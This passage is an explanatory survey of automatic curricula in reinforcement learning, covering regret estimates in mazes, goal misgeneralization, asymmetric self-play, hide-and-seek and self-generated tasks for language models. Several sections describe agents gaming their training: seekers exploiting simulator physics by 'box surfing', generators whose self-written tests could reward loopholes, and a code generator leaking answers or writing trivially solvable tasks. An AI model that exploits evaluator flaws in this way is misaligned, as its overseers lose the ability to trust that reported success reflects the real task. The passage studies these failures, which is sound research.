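| Always solved | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Never solved | 0.90 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

Positive value loss ranks the mazes in the reverse of their true order. The estimate based on the best return does not distinguish the mastered maze from the half-mastered one. In a real run, the predictions improve as the solver moves and sees more of the maze, so the errors are usually smaller.

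### What "No Regrets" measured

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these estimates pick out levels the solver can learn from. They used four settings: Minigrid, which is the standard grid maze, single-robot and multi-robot versions of JaxNav, and XLand-Minigrid. JaxNav, which they built, simulates wheeled robots that steer by laser range readings through an 11-metre-square map. XLand-Minigrid draws its tasks from three million sets of rules about what the solver must achieve and how objects interact.

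For their main test, Rutherford and colleagues took the best solver that Prioritized Level Replay had produced in one-robot JaxNav and ran it on random levels. They selected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and ran the solver on them again to compute each score. The best-return estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. They suspect that the value network causes this, because it predicts poorly when the solver sees little of the map.

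The stores of levels showed the same problem during training. Methods meant to find the solver's weaknesses were choosing levels that it solved more often than random ones. The solver succeeded on an average of 69% of attempts at random levels, compared with about 85% on the levels stored by Prioritized Level Replay and 94% to 97% on those stored by ACCEL. The stored levels had an average learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, about the same as random levels and far below the maximum of 0.25.

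A proxy score caused this drift. The curriculum was not meant to favour mastered levels, whose true regret is zero. In XLand-Minigrid, the shift also grew during training, as Prioritized Level Replay moved from rule sets about as complex as random ones towards simpler ones. Inspecting the levels might not have revealed the problem. In JaxNav, the levels chosen by Prioritized Level Replay and those chosen by learnability had similar numbers of walls and similar path lengths, although the learnability set was far more useful for training.

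### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative measures the success rate directly. In JaxNav, after every 50 training updates, the solver plays each of 5,000 random levels repeatedly. The program keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the solver trains on those until the next round. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%. The extra attempts add little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels at once on a graphics chip. A one-robot run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL.

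To compare the trained solvers, the researchers generated 10,000 random solvable levels and found the ones each solver did worst on. They then ran each solver again on its worst levels, to reduce the effect of bad luck in the first run. In one-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but learnability sampling did clearly better on the worst levels. The same was true in Minigrid, where the methods differed little on a set of mazes designed by people. With four robots, learnability sampling beat every alternative, while the older methods did no better than training on random levels.

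Two further experiments point to the estimates as the cause. In one-robot JaxNav, a program can check whether a level is solvable, so the researchers could score only the solvable levels by their failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This worked as well as learnability sampling. The same score did badly when they included unsolvable levels, which have the highest failure rate. They also replaced the best-return estimate with learnability in Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, and both methods improved. Regret was therefore a reasonable target in these worlds, and replaying stored levels was a reasonable way to pursue it, but the estimates of regret were poor.

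In JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, the researchers also tried treating every level the same if the solver sometimes completed it and sometimes failed. This did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the older methods. Much of the benefit thus came from dropping the levels that the solver always or never completes, rather than from scoring the remaining levels precisely.

### Newer scores and harder mazes

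*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the learnability score because of these findings. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that p(1 − p) is zero for any level the solver has never completed, even if the level is feasible and the solver should learn it.

Other researchers have tried to improve the regret estimate. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRACED* that errors in the value network capture only part of regret. They train a second network to predict what the solver will see next and add its error to positive value loss. They also raise a level's priority when practice on it precedes a fall in estimated regret on the other levels, which suggests that the practice helps there too. After the same number of training updates, their solvers completed 22% more test mazes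 than ACCEL's, with about 6% more computing time. The prediction-error term could itself cause drift in a world with random events, because some levels would stay unpredictable however long the solver trained.

Cho and colleagues also ran each method once for much longer, to 45,000 updates. Performance levelled off and then oscillated, both for their method and for ACCEL, which is partly why they report results at 10,000 updates. Short comparisons may therefore miss this behaviour. Theory allows such cycles before the players reach equilibrium, but one run per method is not enough to establish the cause.

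Mead and colleagues ran the most demanding retest, with eight training runs per method. Their new estimate measures missed opportunities within an attempt. Suppose the solver reaches a square from which the value network predicts a return of 0.80, then takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. The earlier prediction suggests that a better policy could have earned about 0.80, so the level scores highly. Any level the solver has never completed scores zero, because the network could overestimate the return on an impossible level.

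The experiments tested solvers on plain mazes, mazes where a locked door blocks the way, and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the average share of test levels solved. "Replay" means Prioritized Level Replay and "editing" means ACCEL.

| Source of training levels | Plain mazes | Locked-door mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
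| Learnability sampling | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay, best return so far | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay, new estimate | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| Editing, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| Editing, best return so far | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| Editing, new estimate | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Trained generator, whole level at once | 34% | 8% | – |
| Trained generator, level built during play | 96% | 93% | 49% |

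In the locked-door experiments, choosing levels by a bad score was much worse than choosing them at random. Agents trained with replay based on positive value loss solved 3% of the test mazes, while agents trained on random levels solved 52%. Replacing only the score raised the replay result to 84%.

Both trained generators in the table use the new estimate, but only one works. The generator that builds whole levels in advance did far worse than random placement, and Mead and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of variety in its levels. Their own generator fills in each part of the maze only when the solver is about to see it. This ties its reward more closely to particular placements, and because the solver's movements are partly random, the levels also vary more. When they trained this generator on either of the older estimates instead, the results were no better than with random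 levels and usually worse.

A trained generator matters more in larger mazes, where random placement rarely produces a level that requires the key. When training levels measured 21 by 21 squares instead of 13 by 13, solvers trained with the new generator still completed 80% of the locked-door tests. The scores of solvers trained with replay and editing, using the same new estimate, fell to 43% and 31%. The generator took about four times as long to train.

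The ranking changed in Sokoban, where editing with the older best-return estimate did best and learnability sampling almost completely failed. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, so a solver starts with few successes to learn from. The objection that p(1 − p) ignores unsolved levels fits this result but cannot fully explain it, because the more successful scores are also low or zero for levels the solver has never completed. The test sets were also small, with eight mazes or twenty Sokoban levels, and Rutherford and colleagues criticise hand-picked tests of this kind as arbitrary. There is strong evidence that the older estimates can fail badly, but no replacement has yet performed best in every setting.

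### Whether regret can correct a solver's goal

The solvers' failures so far could all come from a lack of skill, but a solver can also skillfully pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example, if the cheese is in the top-left corner of every training maze, a simulated mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, it will then navigate skillfully to the empty corner.

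Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether a curriculum that seeks high regret can prevent goal misgeneralization. Their argument concerns the rare training levels, here called telling levels, in which the intended goal and its look-alike lead to different behaviour. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are telling. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training on a fixed mix of levels provides little signal to correct it. But its regret on the telling levels can be close to 1, and a generator that maximises regret would produce only telling levels until the mouse changed its behaviour. The researchers prove that a solver within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of levels from the same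 space. This version of the result assumes that the solver can see the whole level.

They tested this in three kinds of maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish. The dish takes up six channels of the solver's input and the cheese only one, which makes the dish the easier of the two to learn.
- In Keys and Chests, the solver earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Telling levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

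The share of telling levels in the underlying mix ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers trained some solvers on random levels from this mix, some with Prioritized Level Replay and some with ACCEL, then tested them all on telling levels. They ran the two replay methods with both an ordinary estimate of regret and an exact one. The exact version finds the best possible return by computing shortest paths and, in Keys and Chests, by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection.

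Solvers trained on random levels needed about 10% of those levels to be telling ones to learn the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one telling level in 100,000. The regret-based methods could learn from so few telling levels because their stores of levels usually held a much larger proportion of them than the underlying mix.

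Several checks support the researchers' explanation. Solvers that failed on telling levels still did well on ordinary ones and reliably reached the corner or the dish, so they had the skill but pursued the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, even 1.5 billion steps of training on random levels did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The correction failed when the method could not find telling levels or could not recognise them. When the mix contained no telling levels, replay had none to store. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and vary telling levels, but its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal even from a mix with no telling levels.

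In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels because the estimate missed levels with high regret. The estimate subtracts the solver's current average return from its best return so far. A solver rarely does well by chance on a level with only three chests, so its best return so far is far below the possible return, and the estimate is too low. ACCEL then filled its store with copies of other levels that the estimate wrongly favoured, so more freedom to create levels made the error worse.

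Two differences may explain why the same kind of estimate worked in the cheese mazes, despite the findings of Rutherford and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtract the solver's measured average return, rather than a network's prediction as in the older formula, so a level the solver has mastered scores close to zero. Their solvers also see the entire maze.

Learnability sampling might do worse on this problem, although the study did not test it. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a success rate of zero on many of the levels that would expose this habit, so their learnability score, p(1 − p), would be zero even though their true regret is the highest.

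Low return is not a safe substitute for high regret either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the methods choose levels with the lowest return, about 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable for most of the mixes they tried, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting solvers did badly even on ordinary levels. But in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) report that choosing kitchens by low return in a cooperative cooking game led to better teamwork than choosing them by regret. They argue that regret suits competition better than cooperation. They had also used a path-finding program to check that players could reach everything in each of their 6,000 kitchens, which probably kept the method from choosing many impossible ones. Their comparison used only three training runs, so it is weak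 evidence against regret in general.

The goal study is the strongest evidence so far that a curriculum can correct a solver's goal. Its central assumption is that the reward is correct on levels that reveal which goal the solver is pursuing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. If the evaluator also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the mouse's regret there would be zero, and the curriculum would skip the levels that could correct it.

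### What small simulated worlds can and cannot test

Mazes give researchers control they rarely have elsewhere. They can set the share of informative levels to one in 100,000, compute the best possible return, and swap one score for another while leaving everything else unchanged. This let them show that when regret-based curricula failed, the regret estimates were the cause. Nobody can compute the best possible result for a language model working on an open-ended problem, so researchers usually cannot make the same comparison.

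The worlds are also small, even in the newer experiments. Mead and colleagues' larger training mazes have 441 squares, and each run fits on one graphics chip. Many of the best results come from fixed rules that select or edit levels, so there is less evidence about generators that learn.

The generators in these experiments also have no control over the evaluator. They can move the cheese but cannot change the rule that reaching it earns a point. At worst, they can waste the solver's time or exploit a flaw that the designers left in the reward. Experiments in which people fix the reward in advance therefore cannot show how often a generator that also writes the tests would learn to put flaws in those tests.

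## Experiments with goal-setting agents and open-ended worlds

A maze generator can wall off the goal, so designers need a scoring rule that discourages unsolvable mazes. Asymmetric self-play avoids impossible tasks by requiring the generator, Alice, to reach a state herself before she can set it as a goal for the solver, Bob. Systems that write whole worlds as code usually have no such safeguard, and in some the generator also writes the test for success.

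### How Alice earns her reward

In the original version, Alice earns more the longer Bob takes. If she reaches her final state in t_A steps and he needs t_B steps, Sukhbaatar and colleagues set the rewards to

Alice: γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob fails, t_B is all the time that Alice left him, t_max − t_A. A failure therefore earns her γ(t_max − 2t_A), or nothing if she used up half the limit or more.

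In the grid world with the light switch, key and door, the limit was 80 steps and γ was 0.1. If Alice sets a task in 5 steps and Bob fails it, she earns 7 points. If the task takes her 30 steps and Bob fails it, she earns only 2. If it takes her 10 steps and Bob completes it in 12, she earns 0.2. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the shortest task that Bob can't finish. Similarly, a speed bonus steers a regret-based maze generator towards the easiest maze its solver still fails.

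Training in this world produced the intended kind of curriculum. In one run the researchers examined closely, Alice at first touched no objects, then began changing one, and later two or three. An Alice who acted at random never changed more than one object, and Bob learned more slowly.

### What a reached goal leaves open

In the repeat version of the game, Alice's actions also solve Bob's task, provided the environment responds to them the same way twice. In the reverse version, where Bob must undo what she did, her actions show only that she could get from the start to her final state, not that Bob can get back. One of the test environments has a car in a valley that must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out. Rolling down is far easier than climbing up, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version there. They point out that in such an environment, Alice could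 keep choosing a task that takes much longer to undo than to do, and would keep earning reward for it even after Bob had found the fastest way back.

A reachable goal can also teach the wrong skill, depending on the conditions in which practice starts. In the grid world, Bob's final task always began in the dark with the door closed, so he first had to turn on the light. When only 30% of practice episodes began in the dark, the reverse version helped him and the repeat version did poorly, although the goals were achievable in both. In the reverse version, Alice often began with the light on and turned it off, so Bob practiced turning it back on. In the repeat version, he usually began with the light already on.

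Reachability does not ensure variety either. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that competition should ensure it if there are finitely many states, actions have predictable results, and the repeat game has reached equilibrium. If Alice earned any reward, Bob would have to be slower than her on some task, and he could improve by copying her route. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, she could earn reward by setting it. Neither can be true at equilibrium, so Bob must know the fastest route between every pair of states.

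The argument works only if Alice can switch to a task she never sets. Real training changes her policy in small steps, based on what she has tried, so she may never discover that Bob is weak on other tasks. She also has no incentive to cover a range of tasks, because her average reward is highest when she sets only the most rewarding one.

The curriculum seems to have drifted in an experiment with a simulated worm that swims by bending two joints. The researchers wanted one agent, Alice, to teach another, Bob, to get from any place to any other. A plot of where Alice stopped, taken at several points in one training run, shows that she favored one direction, and the researchers concede that she was mostly teaching Bob to swim that way. The drift is clear, though the evidence comes from a single run. They suggest training several Alices and encouraging their policies to differ.

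The narrow practice still helped when the worm later had to collect apples and avoid bombs. It began earning reward earlier than worms trained with two methods that reward exploration, although it finished at about the same level as one of them. These comparisons count only the steps spent on the final task, not those spent on self-play.

### A robot arm with penalties and demonstrations

In their robot-arm study, Plappert and colleagues stopped timing the players and rewarded Alice according to whether Bob succeeded. The older, time-based reward gave very similar results when they compared the two. They also added penalties for unwanted goals. Alice's points for each goal were as follows.

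| Alice's goal | Bob succeeds | Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with every object inside the working area | 1 | 6 |
| Valid, with an object outside the working area | −2 | 3 |
| Invalid: nothing moved, or something fell off the table | 0, and the episode ends | 0, and the episode ends |

The working area is the space the gripper can reach and the camera can see. An invalid goal also ends the episode for Alice, who could otherwise have set up to five goals in it.

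The penalty for leaving the working area discourages Alice from setting goals outside it but does not rule them out. She scores three times as much when Bob fails a goal outside the area as when he achieves an ordinary one. On average, she scores more by leaving the area if this raises Bob's failure rate by more than 60 percentage points. For example, if he fails 90% of the goals outside and 20% of those inside, she averages 2.5 points outside and 2.0 inside. Plappert and colleagues do not report how often she set goals outside the area, or how often her goals were invalid.

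The five-goal format creates another loophole. Once Bob fails a goal, he makes no more attempts in that episode, and the program counts every remaining goal as a failure. Alice keeps setting goals, and any valid one inside the working area now earns 6 points, even if it only involves sliding a block slightly more than four centimetres. The reward therefore encourages her to make the first goal hard but gives her no reason to make goals hard after Bob has failed.

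People wrote the success check, a simple rule under which Bob succeeds when every object is within 4 centimetres of its goal position and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal orientation. Alice chooses the goal arrangement but cannot change the rule. The check ignores speed, so a snapshot of a block in mid-fall could in principle count as a goal.

Alice's path also serves as a demonstration. When Bob fails to reach a goal, he learns from his own reward and also trains to copy the actions that took her there. The researchers left out her paths to goals he had achieved, because she might have reached them by accident and by a clumsy route. They also limited how much each round of copying could change his policy.

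To see which components mattered, the researchers removed one at a time in a small version of the experiment with one or two blocks. The test tasks, which Bob never trained on directly, were pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking.

| Component removed | Effect on Bob |
|---|---|
| Copying Alice | Failed every test task |
| Limit on each round of copying | Somewhat slower at lifting and stacking, with some instability |
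| Filter on which paths to copy | Noticeably unstable at flipping |
| Five goals per episode (one instead) | Much slower and less stable learning |

Plappert and colleagues also compared self-play with curricula designed by hand. An agent trained directly on the four test tasks made no progress. The most elaborate hand-made curriculum gradually increased the distance to the goals, the precision of the rotations, and the amount of lifting and stacking. An agent trained on it never learned to lift or stack, while Bob learned all four tasks. But Bob had demonstrations from Alice, which the hand-made curricula lacked, and he failed completely without them. The comparison therefore cannot show that Alice chose better tasks than the researchers did. Much of her advantage may have come from supplying a worked solution with each task.

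A larger version had up to ten objects and used 256 graphics chips to train each policy. After training, Bob could do many tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as setting a table or completing a tangram puzzle. He still had trouble with rolling balls, nesting curved pieces into a rainbow, and stacks of more than three blocks. As training continued, Alice set goals that he achieved less often, while he kept improving against earlier versions of her. Her goals included a tower of blocks held steady with a joint of the arm. The goals became harder and were sometimes inventive, but the study did not measure whether their range widened or narrowed, so it neither confirms nor rules out the kind of drift seen in the worm.

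All of this took place in simulation, because Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) later used asymmetric self-play to train a simulated arm to move a five-centimetre cube, again penalising Alice for goals outside the workspace. They broke Bob's policy into reusable skills and trained a new controller to combine them for each later task. They then transferred the result to a real arm on two tasks, but all the training, including Alice's goal-setting, took place in simulation.

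### Hide-and-seek and the flaws in a simulator

In hide-and-seek, each team's behaviour sets the other team's task, although no agent is assigned to set tasks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders gain a point if they are all out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

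The agents began by running and chasing. New tactics then appeared in this order:

- After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
- After about 100 million, seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
- After about 110 million, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
- After 380 million, seekers began "box surfing". They climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
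- After 458 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, hiders began locking all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Box surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab the box and move with it. This was not evaluator exploitation in the strict sense, because the flaw was in the physics and the score was correct: the seekers did find the hiders.

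The flaw nevertheless changed what both teams learned. Once the seekers could surf, the hiders had to practise locking boxes to prevent a manoeuvre that would be impossible in a real room. When learners set each other's tasks, an exploit discovered by one agent can therefore affect the training of every agent that has to respond to it.

OpenAI's own account of the project, *Emergent tool use*, describes such exploits as quite common. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three besides box surfing. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running. Hiders also got ramps out of the arena by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) describes this exploit too. Seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right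 angle. Baker and colleagues mention agents exploiting inaccuracies in the physics but give no rates for any of these exploits.

The designers' main countermeasure was to penalise agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square. In a simpler arena, they also penalised agents for taking objects outside. They left box surfing possible, and the hiders found a defence against it. The paper names designing environments without such exploits as a problem for future research.

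A side experiment shows that a penalty may achieve little. In this game, the seekers collected food and the hiders lost points for every pellet taken. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and walled them in with boxes, which the rules allowed. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders that went near the walls.

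| Penalty for being near a wall | Training steps before the trapping strategy appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| Only after the preparation period | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

With the penalty always on, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Each stricter version doubled the training needed to discover the strategy, but none prevented it.

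Random variation, which neither team controlled, also seems to have kept the contest going, as dice may have done in backgammon. The agents went through all six stages of tactics when the walls, positions and box shapes were random, but only two when there were no walls and everything else was fixed. The variation did not protect against exploits, however, because only the runs with random walls lasted long enough for box surfing to appear.

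### Generated worlds and who tests for success

Open-ended generators can set goals they have not reached themselves. How easily agents can exploit the evaluator depends largely on who defines success, which differs among the main systems.

POET evolves terrains for simulated walkers, but its terrain generator cannot change the formula that rewards them for walking forward. POET randomly changes features such as the width of gaps or the height of steps. It keeps a new terrain if the walkers do neither too well nor too badly on it, and it favours terrains unlike the earlier ones. A strange terrain can still expose a flaw in the reward formula. The measure of novelty also has a weakness, because two terrains can have different measurements but require the same way of walking.

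*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, which gives the generator more freedom. The solver plays Craftax, a survival game about gathering materials, making tools and descending through increasingly dangerous floors. The generator, a language model, receives an earlier level and the solver's recent success rates, then writes a program for a new level. It can place objects, supply equipment and change rules such as how much damage monsters do. It sets the goal by picking from the game's existing achievements, and the game engine records whether the solver earns them.

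The model can still change what an achievement requires. If it makes a monster very weak, the record that the solver defeated it will be accurate but poor evidence of the solver's skill in the normal game. DiCode limits this risk by running 20% of training in the unaltered game. The researchers also tested the solvers on 1,024 unaltered worlds they had set aside.

DiCode's solvers averaged a return of 48.55 in those worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum. The gap was larger for skills that depend on many earlier steps. DiCode's solvers made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which solvers trained by other methods essentially never did. Each method had the same number of game steps, but on matched hardware DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training took 9, so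 the comparison does not show which would do better with equal computing time.

The researchers also changed parts of DiCode to find the source of the gain.

| Version of DiCode | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Random choice of which earlier level to build on | 46.44 |
| Model picks goals but cannot change the worlds | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the earlier level nor the solver's results | 41.12 |

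The last row suggests that a stream of new worlds does little by itself. The worlds helped when the language model could respond to the solver's progress. The full system normally builds on earlier levels with high learnability scores, p(1 − p). Choosing earlier levels at random instead lowered performance by only two points on average, but wins against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

Another problem in DiCode was that the solver ignored the level's goal and instead pursued the frequent small rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating and collecting materials. This gave the generator misleading feedback, because a level the solver ignored looked the same as one that was too hard. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the solver's recent average return in the normal game.

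About 60% of the programs that the model wrote ran without errors in a short trial, and this rate stayed steady as the curriculum advanced. The trial catches only programs that crash, so a level that runs but does not match its description would pass. The 60% figure therefore does not measure how many levels had this fault.

The paper acknowledges that the learnability score can keep favouring levels decided by luck, as with the guessing task. It suggests also measuring how quickly success rates change, because an agent would make no progress on a level decided purely by chance. It argues that Craftax goals depend mostly on skill, so such levels should be less of a problem there.

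OMNI (2024) adds a language model that chooses tasks it predicts people would find interesting. This can exclude near-copies that a learnability score would accept, such as collecting six pieces of wood after collecting five. But the curriculum then depends on the model's predictions of what is interesting, and may never include a useful but dull exercise.

OMNI-EPIC combines this judgement with generated code, which can include the test for success. If the task is to reach the last of several moving platforms, a test that checks only distance travelled would also pass an agent that fell off and slid along the floor. The language model is not trained on the solver's results, so its training does not reward it for writing such a test, but selection could still favour one.

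A learnability filter would remove tasks whose tests everyone or no one passes. But if the solver occasionally passes a test through a loophole, the task would appear to have the right difficulty. The filter would keep it, and the solver could then learn the loophole. This is a prediction from how the scores work, not a measured result.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games and is built on the company's Gemini language model. After learning from recordings of people, it can practise in a new game on tasks that a Gemini model proposes. Gemini also estimates how well each attempt went, in place of a written test, and the scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. DeepMind has also tried this in worlds created by its Genie 3 model, where AI models supply the world, the task and the score, and no game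 engine keeps an independent record of success. If Gemini scores a failed attempt as a success because it looks like one, the next version of the agent trains on that error.

| System | What shapes the tasks | What decides success | Generator's control over the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | Bob's failures or delays | A comparison with the state Alice reached | Chooses the state but not the rule |
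| POET | Novelty and moderate difficulty | A fixed formula for walking | None |
| DiCode | Learnability and the solver's recent results | The game's record of achievements | Chooses the achievements and can make them easier |
| OMNI-EPIC | Learnability and a model's taste | Code that can come with the generated world | Can write the whole test |
| SIMA 2 | A model's proposals | A model's estimate of each attempt | No written test; a Gemini model both proposes and scores |

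Alice has less room to exploit the evaluator than any other generator here that trains on the solver's failures, because she must reach each goal herself and because people wrote the rule that compares Bob's result with hers. She can still set repetitive or useless goals, but she cannot make Bob's failure look like success.

A system that writes its own tests could gain the first protection if it were required to supply a solution with each task. The solution would prove that the test can be passed, but not that passing it means completing the task as described, and careless tests are usually the easiest to solve.

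## Language models whose tasks are checked by a program

When a language model writes programs or theorems as practice tasks, Python or a proof checker can mark the answers. The generator then has little influence over the marks, much as Alice could not change the rule that compared Bob's result with hers, but it still decides what the solver practises on. In an unusually long experiment with a theorem prover, that control was enough to make the tasks drift, even though every accepted proof was correct.

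### Three kinds of task from one program

*Absolute Zero* trains a single language model as both generator and solver. Each task is built from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The solver sees two of the three and has to work out the third.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output | Compares it with the true output |
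| Abduction | A program and an output | Any input that gives that output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a message | A program that fits them | Runs the proposed program on further pairs |

For deduction and abduction, the generator writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the output. For induction, the generator receives a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs, plus a short message to help the solver. The solver sees five of the ten input-output pairs. The other five make it possible to detect a program that only stores the answers the solver was shown.

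A new program enters training only if it runs without errors, returns a value, avoids the banned modules and gives matching outputs on two runs. Two runs can miss a program whose output varies only occasionally, but more runs would take more computing time.

The first example is a trivial program that returns its input unchanged. The model then writes a starting set of tasks and keeps adding to it. At each step, the researchers give the generator six randomly chosen past tasks and prompt it to write something different. Every valid task joins the store, even if it earned no reward. Old tasks therefore influence new ones both as examples and through the reward. When the researchers used recent tasks as the examples instead, they saw signs of collapse.

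### How much the trained generator adds

The researchers trained several open models this way, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family. One model, which had 7 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and was already specialised in code, improved its average on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

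Most of this gain does not seem to depend on rewarding the generator. On a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. Training the model only on its answers still raised the average to 45.4%, although the tasks could still change in that version because the same weights wrote them. Removing the six example tasks lowered the average more, to 43.8%.

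*CompassPlay* includes a similar comparison for the code-specialised model. Adding the *Absolute Zero* reward for the generator raised coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9% but left mathematics at about 48%. The version without the reward had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, both comparisons suggest that high overall scores are weak evidence for the value of the generator's reward, since a model trained without it achieves most of the same performance.

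### Hints, leaks and needless complexity

Many of the task programs in *Absolute Zero* contained comments explaining the code, and some contained variables that gave away the answer. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed the comments. They suggest that comments act as hints, which can help the solver complete tasks it otherwise couldn't.

Removing the revealing variables also lowered performance on the model's own tasks, so the researchers kept those variables. They argue that the solver may still learn by reasoning towards an answer it can see. However, performance on those tasks would also drop if the leaked answers had been inflating the score.

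In another experiment, the generator had to build new programs out of old ones, which was meant to make the programs progressively harder. It often wrote a new program that simply returned the old program's result.

Other programs were needlessly complicated. In one abduction task printed in the paper, the model's output describes a puzzle that requires deep reasoning to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list. The code uses the length of the list but never its contents, and a final "transformation" leaves every number unchanged. Any list of 20 items is therefore a correct answer.

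Induction tasks allow a more systematic comparison, because the solver writes its own version of a program that the generator wrote earlier. The generator's versions scored an average of 0.27 points higher on a standard measure of how hard code is to follow. The researchers conclude that the generator often makes code look more convoluted than necessary, though the difference is small.

Measures of both complexity and variety rose during training. However, one of the variety measures is the number of edits needed to turn a new program into the example programs. That number can rise simply because programs get longer, so its increase does not rule out a loss of variety.

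### A theorem prover that drifted towards "or"

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a much longer experiment. They tested how many of 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, from school exercises to undergraduate level, a model could prove with enough practice. Software had translated the problems from ordinary mathematical writing. This translation sometimes produces false statements, so they removed problems that a prover could refute or that another language model judged unprovable. They also removed the easiest problems.

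They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with extensive earlier training in Lean. Three copies of it took separate roles as the solver, the generator and a "guide" that grades the generator's theorems. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target problem that the solver has never proved, the generator writes one theorem that should be related to it but simpler.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks every proof.
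3. The guide grades each new theorem.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it proves no more than half the time, and the generator trains on its reward.

The generator's reward for a theorem is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that prove it. The reward is zero if all eight attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The full method multiplies this reward by the guide's grade, from 0 to 8. For example, a lemma that would directly help with the target gets 4 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or", the grade is zero however relevant the theorem is.

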